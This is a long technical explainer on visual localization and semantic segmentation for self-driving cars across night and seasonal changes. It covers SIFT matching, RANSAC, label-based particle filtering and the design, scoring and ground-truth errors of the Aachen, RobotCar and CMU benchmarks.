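# Camera perception in self-driving cars across day, night and the seasons: segmentation, localization and safety assurance

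## How a car locates itself by camera, and what night and winter change

Visual localization means working out from a camera image where the camera was and which way it pointed. Together these are called the pose, which is described by six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. A self-driving car needs its pose relative to a stored map because the map describes parts of the road ahead that the car's sensors may not yet reach. The software locates each new image, called the query image, in this map.

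*Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues at Ford, 2019) derives how accurately a car must locate itself from the dimensions of American roads and cars. A freeway lane is 3.6 m wide and the widest passenger vehicle is 2.1 m, which leaves 0.75 m on either side of a centred car. After allowing for curves and errors in orientation, the maximum sideways error is 0.57 m on freeways and 0.29 m on local streets, where the heading must also be correct to within half a degree. The system may exceed these limits undetected only about once in 100 million hours of driving.

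A car needs an accurate heading to use its map as well as to stay in lane. A heading error of half a degree shifts a map point 50 m ahead by 44 cm, so the software can misjudge where the lane runs at that distance even if the car's position is exact. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Neish and Manning, 2022) places localization before perception, prediction, planning and control, and notes that its errors carry through to all of them.

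Satellite positioning alone does not meet these limits, because GPS is accurate to between 1 and 5 m under an open sky. Ford's research car combined a satellite receiver with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and an inertial unit (which measures acceleration and rotation), since no single technology was sufficient in all weather and traffic. Many vehicles combine sensors in a similar way, with camera localization as one input among several. Such a car can still locate itself correctly when the camera pose is wrong, provided the system detects which input is faulty.

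### From image to pose

In the usual method, a survey vehicle photographs the streets before the car sets out, and software picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a window, that recur in several photographs. Each photograph fixes a line of sight to the point, and the point lies where these lines cross. Repeating this triangulation over a whole district produces a 3D point map. Each point in the map has one or more descriptors, which are lists of numbers that summarize how the small patch of image around the point looked. In *Long-Term Visual Localization Revisited*, Toft, Maddern and colleagues (2022) built one test map of 6.77 million points from 20,862 images, all taken under an overcast November sky.

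On the road, the software extracts points and descriptors from the query image in the same way. A point and its descriptor form a local feature. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) fully describes the best-known hand-designed kind, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). SIFT blurs the image by increasing amounts, subtracts each version from the next, and keeps the pixels whose values are higher or lower than those of all 26 neighbours in position and scale. A 500 by 500 pixel image typically yields about 2,000 such points. SIFT then measures how steeply and in which direction the brightness changes around each point. It sorts these gradients into eight directions within each cell of a 4 by 4 grid, which gives a descriptor of 128 numbers.

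The design cancels simple changes in lighting. Adding the same amount to every pixel leaves the differences between pixels unchanged. Multiplying every pixel by a constant multiplies all 128 numbers by the same constant, and rescaling the list to a fixed length removes that factor. Learned features instead use a neural network trained to choose the points, describe them, or both.

To match a feature, the software looks for the map point with the nearest descriptor. Lowe accepted the match only if the nearest descriptor was less than 0.8 times as far away as the second nearest. In his experiments, this test removed 90% of the false matches and less than 5% of the correct ones. But cities have many near-identical windows, and Toft and colleagues note that up to 99% of the matches can be wrong in large or complex scenes.

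Averaging over such data is unreliable, because a single gross error can pull the result far off. The standard remedy is RANSAC (random sample consensus). *Random Sample Consensus* (Fischler and Bolles, 1981) introduced it with this problem in mind, to find the point from which a camera photographed known landmarks. Computing a pose from matches between image points and map points is called the perspective-n-point problem, or PnP. Three correct matches narrow the pose to a few candidates. RANSAC draws three matches at random, computes the candidate poses, and counts how many of the remaining matches agree with each one. A match agrees if its map point, projected into the image from that pose, lands close to the matched feature. After many draws, RANSAC keeps the pose with the most support and recomputes it from all the matches that agree.

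*Long-term Visual Localization using Semantically Segmented Images* (Stenborg, Toft and Hammarstrand, 2018) describes a SIFT-based system for locating a car. The system counted a match as agreeing if it landed within 6 pixels, and it ignored any image with 7 or fewer agreeing matches.

RANSAC needs far more attempts when fewer of the matches are correct. If a fraction *w* of them is correct, three random draws are all correct with probability *w*³, so the procedure needs 1/*w*³ attempts on average. That is 8 attempts when half the matches are correct, 125 when a fifth are, and a million when one in a hundred is. Changed lighting lowers *w*. If it leaves only a few correct matches in the whole image, more attempts do not help, because a false pose may by chance fit as many matches as the true one.

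Current systems make the problem easier by starting with a coarse search. In image retrieval, a network condenses each stored photograph into one descriptor for the whole image, and the software finds the photographs most similar to the query. Sarlin, Cadena and colleagues (2018), in *From Coarse to Fine*, group the retrieved photographs by the map points they share, match local features only against the points in each group, and finish with PnP and RANSAC. Retrieval copes with changed conditions much better than direct matching of local features because it uses the whole image, but by itself it places the camera only somewhere near a stored photograph. Panek, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Structureless Visual Localization*, still call this two-stage scheme the state of the art, and recent work builds on it. *ImLoc* (2026) keeps the retrieval step and the final PnP with RANSAC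 but stores ordinary photographs instead of a fixed set of map points. *Recovering from Pose-Selection Failures in Repeated Visual Localization* (2026) describes tests that retrieve up to 200 reference images per query and match them with learned features. A moving car can also use its last pose and its measured motion since then to choose which part of the map to search.

### Semantic segmentation and its score

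Semantic segmentation assigns an object class, such as road, building, vegetation or sky, to every pixel of the same image, whereas feature extraction picks out only a few thousand points. The neural network that does this, the segmenter, learns from images that people have labelled by hand. The standard collection for driving is Cityscapes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes its 5,000 finely labelled street images, each of which took more than an hour and a half to label. Segmenters are scored on 19 classes.

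The usual score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class,

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP (true positives) counts the pixels of the class that the segmenter labelled correctly, FP (false positives) the pixels it wrongly gave to the class, and FN (false negatives) the pixels of the class that it missed. The mIoU is the average over classes. Take an image of 1,000 pixels, of which 500 are road, 400 building and 100 pole. Suppose the segmenter gets every building pixel right but also labels 20 road pixels and 60 pole pixels as building.

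| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 480 | 0 | 20 | 480/500 = 96.0% |
| Building | 400 | 80 | 0 | 400/480 = 83.3% |
| Pole | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40/100 = 40.0% |

The mIoU is 73.1%, although 92% of the pixels are labelled correctly. Averaging over classes prevents good results on large surfaces from obscuring a failure on small ones. Within a class, objects that fill more pixels still have more weight, as Cordts and colleagues acknowledge, so a nearby car counts far more than a distant one. In practice, the pixel counts are totalled over a whole test set rather than a single image.

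### Night

A camera can compensate for low light in two main ways. It can amplify the sensor's signal, which also amplifies the noise, or keep the shutter open longer, which blurs anything moving relative to the camera. During an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 46 cm. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, lists underexposure, noise, poorer colour and motion blur as the usual defects of low-light images. Noise and blur both affect feature detectors, which rely on image gradients, because noise adds false gradients and blur removes real ones.

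Night images are also too bright in places. *Night-time Scene Parsing with a Large Real Dataset* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2020) compared the brightness of 4,297 night driving images with that of the daytime images of Cityscapes. Most daytime pixels lay between 20% and 60% of the brightness range, while the night images had far more pixels in the darkest tenth. The number of overexposed pixels was similar, but by day these were mostly sky, which is easy to label, while at night they could be headlights, street lamps or traffic lights. Buildings merged into the dark background, and glare destroyed the outlines of cars. Very dark and overexposed pixels retain little detail that later processing could recover. People also find night images harder to label. Two annotators labelling the same night images disagreed on 9.8% of the pixels, against about 4% in a similar check on Cityscapes.

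The light also changes direction at night, when it comes from street lamps and the car's own lights instead of the sun and sky, so ledges and window frames cast different shadows or none. Lowe names two kinds of lighting change that SIFT's normalization does not cancel, and both occur at night: saturation of the sensor, and light that falls unequally on surfaces facing different ways. Stenborg and colleagues add that the step that selects the points is also very sensitive to lighting. If it selects different points at night than it did when the map was made, their descriptors cannot be matched correctly, however good the descriptor is.

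Localization is much less accurate at night. *Residual Learning for Image Point Descriptors* (2023) reports that, in tests with photographs of the old town of Aachen, SIFT placed 82.3% of the daytime images within 0.25 m and 2 degrees of the true pose, but only 45.0% of the night images. This percentage is called the localization rate. The original night photographs in that collection were taken with a phone that corrects for high contrast, and Toft and colleagues consider the dark, blurred images from a moving car significantly harder.

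Night may also need its own remedies. Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) found in *LiDSeg* that the channels of an image change largely together in fog, rain and snow, with a correlation above 0.8, whereas at night the correlation was about 0.5.

### The seasons

Some seasonal changes affect only appearance. Leaves turn from green to brown, wet asphalt darkens, and a low winter sun casts long shadows whose edges a detector can pick up as features of the street. The sun can also shine straight into the lens. The map's 3D points have not moved, so in principle a descriptor with enough invariance to changes in lighting, weather and season would still match them.

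Other changes affect geometry. When a tree loses its leaves, map points that lay on the outer leaves in July have no match in January, and the camera now sees branches and perhaps a house front that the crown used to hide. Snow covers kerbs and lane markings, and ploughed snow forms roadside banks that are not in a summer map. Better descriptors cannot fix this, because the points to be matched are gone. Class labels do not fully fix it either, because a correct label contradicts the map where the map has vegetation and the winter camera sees the house behind it. Toft and colleagues identify changes in the appearance and geometry of vegetation as the main difficulty in one of their three test collections, which covers suburbs and parks as well as city streets.

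### Domain shift

Night and winter also cause problems for segmenters through domain shift, a difference between the conditions a network was trained on and those it is used in. Cordts and colleagues recorded the Cityscapes dataset in spring, summer and fall. They deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, which they believed needed specialized datasets, so a segmenter trained only on their images has had no examples of snow-covered streets. Milder differences can also affect performance. A network they tested scored 3.8 percentage points higher on images from the end of the recording year than on the whole test set, which they attributed to the softer light of a cloudy fall.

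In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) define normal conditions as daytime and clear weather with no snow on the ground. They collected labelled images of fog, night, rain and snow to measure how networks perform outside those conditions. Networks trained on normal conditions did severely worse on these images. Part of the loss comes from the training, but part may remain however the networks are trained, since even people can't make out some regions of the images.

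Stenborg and colleagues proposed basing localization on the segmenter. Each point in their map has a position and a class but no appearance descriptor, and the software compares that class with the one the segmenter assigns at the corresponding place in the query image. A wall is labelled as building at noon and at midnight, and a tree as vegetation with or without its leaves, provided the segmenter classifies them correctly in all conditions. In their example of one street photographed at different times, the labels vary less than the colours and textures do, but large areas around a tree and on the sidewalk have the wrong class. Measurements are therefore needed to establish whether class labels are more stable than local appearance at night and in winter. The result depends on the segmenter, which those conditions also degrade.

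## Why object classes should outlast appearance, and what they give up

The case for localizing by object class rests on three premises: an object keeps its class when the light or the season changes, the segmenter recovers that class in every condition the car drives in, and the arrangement of classes in an image differs enough from place to place to fix the camera's pose. If all three held, a map made on one September day would serve the whole year. The first is nearly true, whether the second holds depends on the segmenter's training, and the third fails on some ordinary roads.

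### Why classes are more stable than appearance

Most surfaces along a street have the same class all year. Bare trees reveal houses that leaves hid in summer, but snow is the more awkward exception. Cityscapes has classes for road, sidewalk and terrain but none for snow, so even a person may be unsure how to label a snow-covered verge.

Local appearance is less stable, and no design of descriptor can fully cure this. Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, in *In Search of Illumination Invariants*, proved that no function of a single image can both ignore lighting and tell objects apart, even for matte surfaces under one distant light. The brightness of a matte surface at a pixel is its reflectance *a* multiplied by *s*·*n*, where the vector *s* gives the direction and strength of the light and *n* is the direction the surface faces. Take any two images, with brightness *I* and *J* at the same pixel,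 and suppose that they show one surface under two lights, *s* and *l*:

*I* = *a* (*s*·*n*) and *J* = *a* (*l*·*n*).

Eliminating the reflectance leaves

*I* (*l*·*n*) = *J* (*s*·*n*),

which constrains only the shape of the surface. Chen and colleagues show that, for almost any pair of lights, some smooth surface satisfies this equation across the whole image. The reflectance then follows from either of the first two equations. So any two images could show the same object in different light, even a photograph of a hedge and a photograph of a house. A function that ignores lighting must therefore give both images the same value. Because this applies to every pair of images, the function gives every image the same value and can't recognize anything.

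The theorem also applies to segmenters, since their labels are a function of the image. Segmenters overcome this limit by using knowledge from outside the image. A surface that looks like a hedge in one light and a house in another is mathematically possible but isn't found in streets, and a network trained on many streets learns which surfaces are likely. Learned descriptors can overcome the limit in the same way, because the proof does not apply to methods that have several images of the same object in different light. Even SIFT is partly robust to changes in lighting, because it sorts brightness gradients by direction. Chen and colleagues found that this direction changes little when the light moves, and checked the result on 1,280 images of 20 objects. The theorem is therefore not a reason to prefer classes to descriptors in general. Both depend on prior knowledge, which for trained networks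 depends on the range of conditions in the training images.

### The segmenter takes over the burden

Toft, Olsson and Kahl (2017), in *Long-term 3D Localization and Pose from Semantic Labellings*, tried to compute a camera's pose from only the labels of a single image. They observed that this moves the localization problem into the segmentation. Any progress in segmentation then improves localization too, but localization fails wherever segmentation does. On a snowy road in Oxford, their segmenter often labelled the white ground as a car. In one image it found no pavement at all, so the software had no road edge to compare with the map.

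In 2019, segmenters still did not recover the same classes in all conditions, according to *A Cross-Season Correspondence Dataset for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Larsson, Stenborg and colleagues, 2019). The paper attributed this mainly to training images that covered only a few conditions. It also noted that even rather noisy segmentations had improved localization compared with using no classes. Noisy labels can help because they only have to agree with the map better at the true pose than at other poses.

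The labels don't have to be correct either. The same segmenter usually labels both the map and the query image, so if it labels a hedge as a building in both, the labels still match. Errors are harmful when they appear in some conditions but not others. In *Fine-Grained Segmentation Networks*, Larsson, Stenborg and colleagues (2019) go further and have the network learn its own classes, which need not mean anything to a person as long as they stay the same across seasons.

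### What a label reveals about position

All the pixels inside a region labelled "building" are alike, so the information about position lies in the regions' outlines. According to Toft, Olsson and Kahl, the two edges of the road give the car's sideways position, poles give its position along the road, and the line where distant trees meet the sky gives the camera's rotation. The mix of classes also gives a rough idea of the place, since a park contains more vegetation than a city centre.

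Outlines are less precise than feature points, because segmenters often draw them slightly out of place. In an image 1,024 pixels wide that covers an angle of 60 degrees, an outline 10 pixels off misplaces an object 20 m away by 23 cm, most of the 29 cm that Ford's analysis allows on local streets. Toft, Olsson and Kahl compared their label-based method with LIFT, an early learned feature. When LIFT found the pose, its estimate was often accurate to within centimetres, while well-constrained poses from labels tended to be off by a few decimetres or half a metre.

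This loss of detail is an extreme case of a general trade-off. Pautrat, Larsson and colleagues (2020), in *Online Invariance Selection for Local Feature Descriptors*, argue that a descriptor becomes less informative as it becomes more invariant. SIFT, for example, aligns each descriptor with the main gradient direction around the point, so it still works if the camera tilts. A variant called Upright SIFT skips this step and matches better when the images are not rotated, because its descriptors still differ between vertical and horizontal edges. Pautrat and colleagues compute four descriptors for each point, with and without invariance to rotation and to lighting, and weight them separately in each part of the image. This helps when only half of a scene is in shadow. Class labels can't be adjusted in this way, so they lose everything that distinguishes one building from another even when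 the conditions don't require it.

A class label carries too little information to identify a single map point. Of the 19 Cityscapes classes, 8 are for things that move, such as cars and pedestrians, which leaves 11 that are useful in a map. Naming one of these 11 conveys at most log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits, and only if all 11 are equally common. If buildings and vegetation each made up 35% of the map points, roads 20% and two other classes 5% each, a label would convey about 2 bits. Identifying one point in the 6.77-million-point map described earlier takes 22.7 bits, so even 11 equally common classes would leave more than 600,000 candidates for each pixel. A SIFT descriptor occupies 1,024 bits, with 8 bits for each of its 128 numbers. Much of that is redundant or varies with the lighting, but enough remains to match individual points.

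Adding classes helps only slowly. Mapillary Vistas, another collection of labelled street images, has 66 classes, 51 of them for stationary things. That raises the maximum to 5.7 bits, but the segmenter must make each additional distinction reliably at night and in winter too.

In return, the map is smaller. Stenborg and colleagues calculated that a SIFT descriptor takes up more than six times as much space as a plain list of class probabilities. Most of their map points had three or fewer plausible classes, so 39 bits per point were enough. For 6.77 million points, that is about 33 MB instead of 867 MB. The whole map shrinks by a smaller proportion, because every point also needs coordinates and a record of where it is visible from.

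### Scoring a pose by its labels

Since a label can't identify a point, the software has to work in the opposite direction from feature matching. It starts with a candidate pose, predicts which classes the camera should see from there, and compares them with the segmented image. Stenborg and colleagues do this with a particle filter, which tracks many candidate poses (particles) at once.

Between images, the filter moves every particle according to the car's measured speed and rotation, with some random variation. It also moves a small fraction back onto the mapped road so that it can recover if its position estimate has drifted sideways. Each new image changes the particles' weights, and the filter occasionally replaces low-weight particles with copies of higher-weight ones.

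Stenborg and colleagues gave every point in the map a set of class probabilities by counting the labels in a 7-by-7-pixel window around it in the mapping images. If 40 of the 49 pixels are labeled building and 9 vegetation, the probabilities are 82% and 18%. The map also records the directions and distances from which each point should be visible.

For each particle, the software projects the visible points into the segmented image and reads the label *c* at the pixel where each one lands. The camera may be seeing the point itself or something in front of it, so the probability of the label is

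*p*(*c* | point) = *q* · *p*(*c* | seen) + (1 − *q*) · *p*(*c* | hidden).

Here *q* is the probability that the camera sees the point, and *p*(*c* | seen) comes from the map. For *p*(*c* | hidden), Stenborg and colleagues started with each class's frequency in the mapping images. They then raised the values for cars, pedestrians and other moving objects by hand and lowered those for stationary ones.

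Without this allowance for hidden points, one parked car could rule out the true pose. If all the pixels around a map point were labelled "building" when the map was made, *p*(car | seen) is zero, which makes the whole product of probabilities zero. Suppose instead that the point is visible with probability *q* = 0.9 and that *p*(car | hidden) is 0.2. Then the label "car" has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the true pose remains possible.

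Most pixels have no map point. For these, the model simply uses *p*(*c*), the overall frequency of the class. The likelihood of the image is the product of the probabilities of all its pixels. Every particle faces the same image, so dividing by the product of *p*(*c*) over all pixels does not affect how the particles compare. The pixels without map points then cancel, and each projected point contributes the ratio

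*r* = *p*(*c* | point) / *p*(*c*).

A ratio above 1 supports the pose and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If cars fill 5% of the pixels, the parked car contributes 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, a mild penalty. Dividing by *p*(*c*) also makes rare classes count for more. If the expected class has probability 0.8, a match on a building contributes 0.8/0.30 ≈ 2.7 when buildings fill 30% of the pixels, while a match on a pole contributes 0.8/0.01 = 80 when poles fill 1%.

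### Errors that occur together

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the labels err independently, and they do not. A segmenter judges each pixel partly by its surroundings, so if it mistakes one part of a wall for vegetation, it will probably mislabel the neighbouring pixels too. A hundred map points on that wall then provide little more evidence than one. Stenborg and colleagues therefore reduce the influence of the image with an exponent:

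new weight = old weight × (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(3/max(*n*, 400)),

where *n* is the number of map points projected into the image. With 400 points or more, the whole image counts as much as three independent points with a typical ratio. Further points do not add to this, because they lie closer together in the image and their errors are more alike. Both 3 and 400 are settings that Stenborg and colleagues chose, not measurements of how strongly the errors are related.

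Laser scanners have the same problem, because neighbouring beams often hit the same object. *A Rigorously Bayesian Beam Model and an Adaptive Full Scan Model* (2014) describes how treating the beams as independent makes a position estimate far too certain. Common remedies are to use fewer beams, set a minimum likelihood for each beam or assume a larger measurement error. In *Robust Onboard Localization in Changing Environments Exploiting Text Spotting* (2022), Zimmerman, Wiesmann and colleagues raised the likelihood of each of an indoor robot's *K* beams to the power 1/*K*, so that a complete scan counts as much as one typical beam.

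An invented example shows the effect of the exponent. Suppose 400 map points land in the image. A point whose label matches the map contributes 0.8/0.3, and one whose label does not match contributes 0.2/0.7. By day, 80% of the points match at the true pose and 60% at a wrong pose nearby. At night, the segmenter makes more errors, and these figures fall to 60% and 55%. The last row describes a snowy verge, which is explained below.

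| Invented case | Matches at true pose | Matches at wrong pose | Weight factor, true pose | Weight factor, wrong pose | Odds from one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 60% | 4.96 | 1.30 | 3.8 to 1 for the true pose |
| Night | 60% | 55% | 1.30 | 0.93 | 1.4 to 1 for the true pose |
| Snowy verge | 60% | 70% | 1.30 | 2.54 | 2.0 to 1 for the wrong pose |

Without the exponent, the daytime odds would be about e^179 to 1, a number with 78 digits. A single image would then eliminate every particle but the best one, and if that image was misleading, the filter could hardly recover. With the exponent, the evidence builds up over several images. Four daytime images give the true pose odds of more than 200 to 1. At night it takes 14 images to exceed 100 to 1, which is less than a second of driving because the cameras that Stenborg and colleagues used took 15 images per second. But this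 assumes that the errors in each image are independent of those in the others.

For the snowy verge, suppose that 100 of the 400 map points lie on a narrow strip of grass to the right of the road. The map labels them as terrain, but snow covers the strip and the segmenter labels it as road. At the true pose, none of these 100 points match. From a pose slightly too far to the left, the same points land further to the right in the image, beyond the mislabelled strip, and all of them match. Of the other 300 points, 80% match at the true pose and 60% at the wrong one. In total, 240 points match at the true pose and 280 at the wrong one.

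Without the exponent, one such image would put the odds for the wrong pose at about e^89 to 1. The exponent does not help against an error that persists from image to image, because the filter multiplies the weights again each time. After seven images, or half a second, the odds for the wrong pose exceed 100 to 1. A car at 50 km/h travels less than 7 m in that time, and a snowy verge can be much longer. A segmenter that makes many scattered errors at night can therefore be less dangerous than one that repeats the same error along a road.

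Stenborg and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. When they examined cases with large errors, they found that the segmenter had often labelled the ground beside the road as road or vegetation, apparently more often when snow covered it. They expected training the segmenter on winter images to help.

### Long walls and forests

The layout of classes does not always identify a place, even when the segmentation is perfect. As a car drives beside a long wall, the map points on the wall move across the image but stay inside the region labelled "building", so the labels fit every position along the wall equally well. The edge of the road still fixes the car's sideways position, but its position along the road has to be estimated from its measured speed, and small errors in speed add up. The same thing happens on a road through a tall forest.

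Stenborg and colleagues found that in such places their filter was biased toward positions from which more map points were visible, which was worse than losing track. If one stretch of a wall had a lot of texture and therefore many map points, the filter shifted its estimate to keep that stretch in view longer.

Their formula accounts for this because the exponent stays at 3/400 below 400 points, so each additional point adds to the total. With the ratios from the example and 80% of points matching, a pose with 400 points in view has its weight multiplied by 4.96, while one with 200 points has it multiplied by 2.23. The filter weights the first pose more than twice as heavily, even though the labels fit both equally well. Above 400 points the bias disappears, because the exponent shrinks as the number of points grows.

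Stenborg and colleagues suggested breaking up uniform scenes by adding classes such as road markings, or separate classes for tree trunks and foliage. They also proposed combining labels with feature points, which can use details the labels don't capture, such as the texture of a wall. *Semantic Match Consistency for Long-Term Visual Localization*, by Toft, Stenborg and colleagues, combines the two. The method first matches SIFT features in the usual way, then uses the labels to score how plausible each match is. Given the direction of gravity and the height of the camera, a single match limits the camera's position to a circle around the map point. The software tries 360 positions on this circle, projects the visible map points from each one, and counts how many land on a pixel of their own class. The highest count is the match's score. RANSAC then samples high-scoring matches more often.

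This makes uniform scenes less harmful. If the camera sees only buildings, correct and incorrect matches receive similar scores, RANSAC draws them about equally often, and the method works much like ordinary feature matching. But unlike a filter that uses only labels, it needs SIFT to supply some correct matches.

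## The benchmarks for localization across day, night and the seasons

Comparing class labels with local features for localization requires photographs of the same streets in different conditions, each with a known camera pose. People can label road pixels by eye but cannot judge a camera's position to within a few centimetres, so an algorithm has to estimate the poses. The usual algorithm is structure from motion, which computes camera poses and 3D points together from overlapping photographs. It relies on the same local features as many of the methods under test. Early benchmarks therefore left out photographs whose features did not match the rest, so most of the remaining images were easy to locate.

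Toft, Sattler and colleagues (2017) avoided this by doing part of the matching by hand in *Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions*. They built three benchmarks from existing image collections. In each, the map comes from images taken in a single reference condition, and the queries include images taken in other conditions.

| | Aachen Day-Night | RobotCar Seasons | Extended CMU Seasons |
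|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Old town of Aachen, Germany | Oxford, UK | Pittsburgh, US, two-thirds of it suburbs and parks |
| Camera for the queries | Hand-held phones | Three on a car, facing left, right and back | Two on the roof of an SUV, facing forward left and forward right |
| Reference condition | Day | Overcast, November | Sun, no leaves, April |
| Reference images | 4,328 | 20,862 | 10,338 |
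| Query images | 922 | 11,934 (5,616 in version 2) | 56,613 |
| Of these, at night | 98 | 2,634 (1,287 in version 2) | None |
| Source of the difficult poses | Matches marked by hand | Lidar alignment | Bundle adjustment with some matches marked by hand |

In Aachen, structure from motion gave the poses of the daytime queries but found too few matches at night. For each of the 98 night photographs, Toft and colleagues picked a daytime photograph taken from nearly the same spot. They marked by hand where 10 to 30 of the daytime photograph's map points appeared in the night photograph, and computed the pose from these matches.

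The Oxford car recorded more than 20 million images in a year, on 100 drives along a 10 km route. The benchmark uses one overcast drive for the map and nine others for the queries: dawn, dusk, night, rainy night, rain, overcast summer, overcast winter, snow and sun. The car's satellite and inertial positions drifted too much to serve as true poses, so the group used the car's lidar, which works in the dark because it supplies its own light. They built a point cloud of each 100 m section of road in each condition and aligned it with the cloud from the reference drive. The alignment algorithm pairs each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, moves the cloud to bring the pairs closer together, and repeats. The group had to correct many alignments by hand because building work or new road layouts had changed the street. The final median error between aligned clouds was below 0.10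 m and 0.5 degrees.

For Pittsburgh, the group tracked SIFT points through each drive and marked matches between drives by hand. Bundle adjustment then refined all the camera poses and 3D points together so that the points projected as closely as possible to their observed positions in the images. The resulting camera positions lay within 0.10 m of those expected from the neighbouring cameras.

In 2022, Toft and colleagues enlarged the CMU benchmark by about 42%, mostly with images of vegetation. They also published about half of the query poses in both car benchmarks, so developers can train networks on images with known poses from several conditions. These images come from different stretches of road than the test images, whose poses remain secret. Developers upload their pose estimates for the test images to a server, which scores them. The revised RobotCar benchmark, version 2, has a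 smaller test set, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the original version.

### How the benchmarks score a pose

The position error is the straight-line distance between the estimated and the true camera position. The orientation error is the smallest angle α that turns one orientation into the other. If *R* and *R*′ are the rotation matrices of the true and estimated poses, α follows from

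2 cos α = trace(*R*⁻¹*R*′) − 1.

A query counts towards the localization rate only if its position and orientation errors are both within a pair of thresholds. The three pairs are 0.25 m and 2 degrees, 0.5 m and 5 degrees, and 5 m and 10 degrees. For the Aachen night images, whose true poses were less certain, Toft and colleagues originally used 0.5 m and 2 degrees, 1 m and 5 degrees, and 5 m and 10 degrees.

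The thresholds were chosen with autonomous driving in mind, but even the tightest pair allows a heading error of 2 degrees, four times Ford's limit for local streets. An error that large shifts a map point 50 m ahead by 1.75 m. The position error also combines sideways, lengthwise and vertical errors, although staying in lane depends mainly on the sideways part. A pose can therefore pass the test and still be unusable for driving.

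### Different nights and different winters

The Oxford car's dark, blurred night images are much harder to locate than Aachen's sharp phone photographs. When Toft and colleagues tested Active Search, which matches SIFT features against the map, it placed 43.9% of the Aachen night images within 5 m and 10 degrees, but only 4.3% of the Oxford ones. It did slightly better on the rainy night in Oxford than on the dry one (5.2% against 3.4%). The group attributed this to the cameras' automatic exposure, which kept the shutter open longer on the dry night and caused more blur. A night score therefore depends partly on camera settings, which a car maker can change.

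The localization rate also depends on how much of the map the software has to search. When the group restricted the search to the correct 100 m section in Oxford, as a rough satellite position might allow, the night rate rose from 4.3% to 12.0%. In the CMU tests they always restricted the search to the correct section, so scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

RobotCar Seasons tests the effects of winter less than its name suggests, because house fronts fill most of the images and change little over the year. Active Search localized 36.6% of the snow images to within 0.25 m and 2 degrees, more than in overcast winter weather (33.1%) or in sunshine (25.0%), where direct light overexposed some images. The CMU images are a better test of how vegetation affects localization. In the original version of that benchmark, Active Search localized 52.5% of the images without leaves,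 which resemble the map, but only 28.8% of those with leaves. The CMU benchmark has no category for snow, and none of the three benchmarks includes snow after dark.

### How much a score can vary by chance

With 98 night photographs in the original Aachen benchmark, a single photograph changes the score by about one percentage point. If a method succeeds on a fraction *p* of *n* independent images, the standard error of its score is

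√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Active Search located 43 of the 98 photographs, or 43.9%. The standard error is √(0.439 × 0.561/98) = 0.050, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 34% to 54%.

Comparing two methods on the same photographs is more precise, because only the ones on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 12 of the 98 photographs and one method is right on 9 of those. That method leads by 6 percentage points, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 15% of the time.

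RobotCar Seasons has many more night images, but they are not independent. Its three cameras take pictures at the same moment, so the 678 dry-night images in the version 2 test set come from only 226 places. At a score of 43%, the standard error is 1.9 points if every image is treated as independent and 3.3 points if only each place is. Even 3.3 points is too low, because neighbouring places share the same street and light.

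Each condition in RobotCar Seasons also comes from a single drive, so "night" means one night in Oxford and "snow" means one snowy day. A single drive can't show how much the results would vary from one night or snowfall to the next, no matter how many images the car took.

### Errors in the reference poses

The ground-truth poses also contain errors. To estimate these errors for Aachen at night, Toft and colleagues recomputed each pose from only some of its hand-marked points. This typically shifted the pose by 36 cm and 1 degree, so even a perfect method would often have missed a threshold of 0.25 m.

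The errors turned out to be larger than that. *Reference Pose Generation for Long-term Visual Localization via Learned Features* (Zhang, Sattler and Scaramuzza, 2020) corrected the poses by rendering the 3D model of the town from each supposed camera position. When a pose is wrong, features in the rendering are offset from the same features in the photograph, and the offsets show how the camera has to move. Zhang and colleagues matched the two images with D2-Net, a learned feature that works despite darkness and flaws in the rendering, then recomputed the pose and repeated the process five times. For 11 of the 98 photographs, the old and new poses differed by more than 5 m or 10 degrees, so a method that found the correct pose would have received no credit on those images.

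Scores rose sharply with the new poses. A system based on D2-Net placed 18.4% of the night photographs within 0.25 m and 2 degrees of the old poses, and the same estimates scored 74.5% against the new ones. Since D2-Net also helped to produce the new poses, they might favour methods that use it. But R2D2, a different learned feature, gained just as much (from 19.4% to 75.5%), and renderings from the new poses visibly fitted the photographs better. Active Search gained less, from 13.3% to 39.8%. The new poses therefore probably don't give D2-Net a special advantage, but they may give a smaller one to learned features in general.

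*On the Limits of Pseudo Ground Truth in Visual Camera Re-localisation* (2021) found the same problem in two other widely used datasets, where results varied with the algorithm that produced the reference poses. Such a benchmark measures how closely a method reproduces that algorithm's poses, which can favour methods that work similarly. For example, the reference poses in Extended CMU Seasons rely on SIFT tracks. That could give SIFT a slight advantage over class labels at the tightest threshold, though probably not at 5 m.

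Zhang and colleagues also extended the benchmark into Aachen v1.1. They took 119 more night photographs, each paired with a daytime photograph from almost the same spot to provide a starting pose. They kept the 93 for which they could compute a reliable pose, which probably removed some of the hardest images. Version 1.1 has 191 night photographs and 6,697 reference images, and its night images now have the same thresholds as the other benchmarks. The larger night set reduces the standard error at a score of 43% from 5.0 to 3.6 percentage points.

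The best methods have little room left to improve at the loosest threshold. *ImLoc* placed 99.0% of the night photographs within 5 m and 10 degrees, which is all but two of the 191. At 0.25 m and 2 degrees, it scored 74.3%, against 73.3% for the best earlier method in the comparison, a difference of only two photographs. Some reference poses may also still be wrong. *ImLoc* gives an example in which structure from motion assigned almost the same position to two photographs of different but very similar parts of a building.

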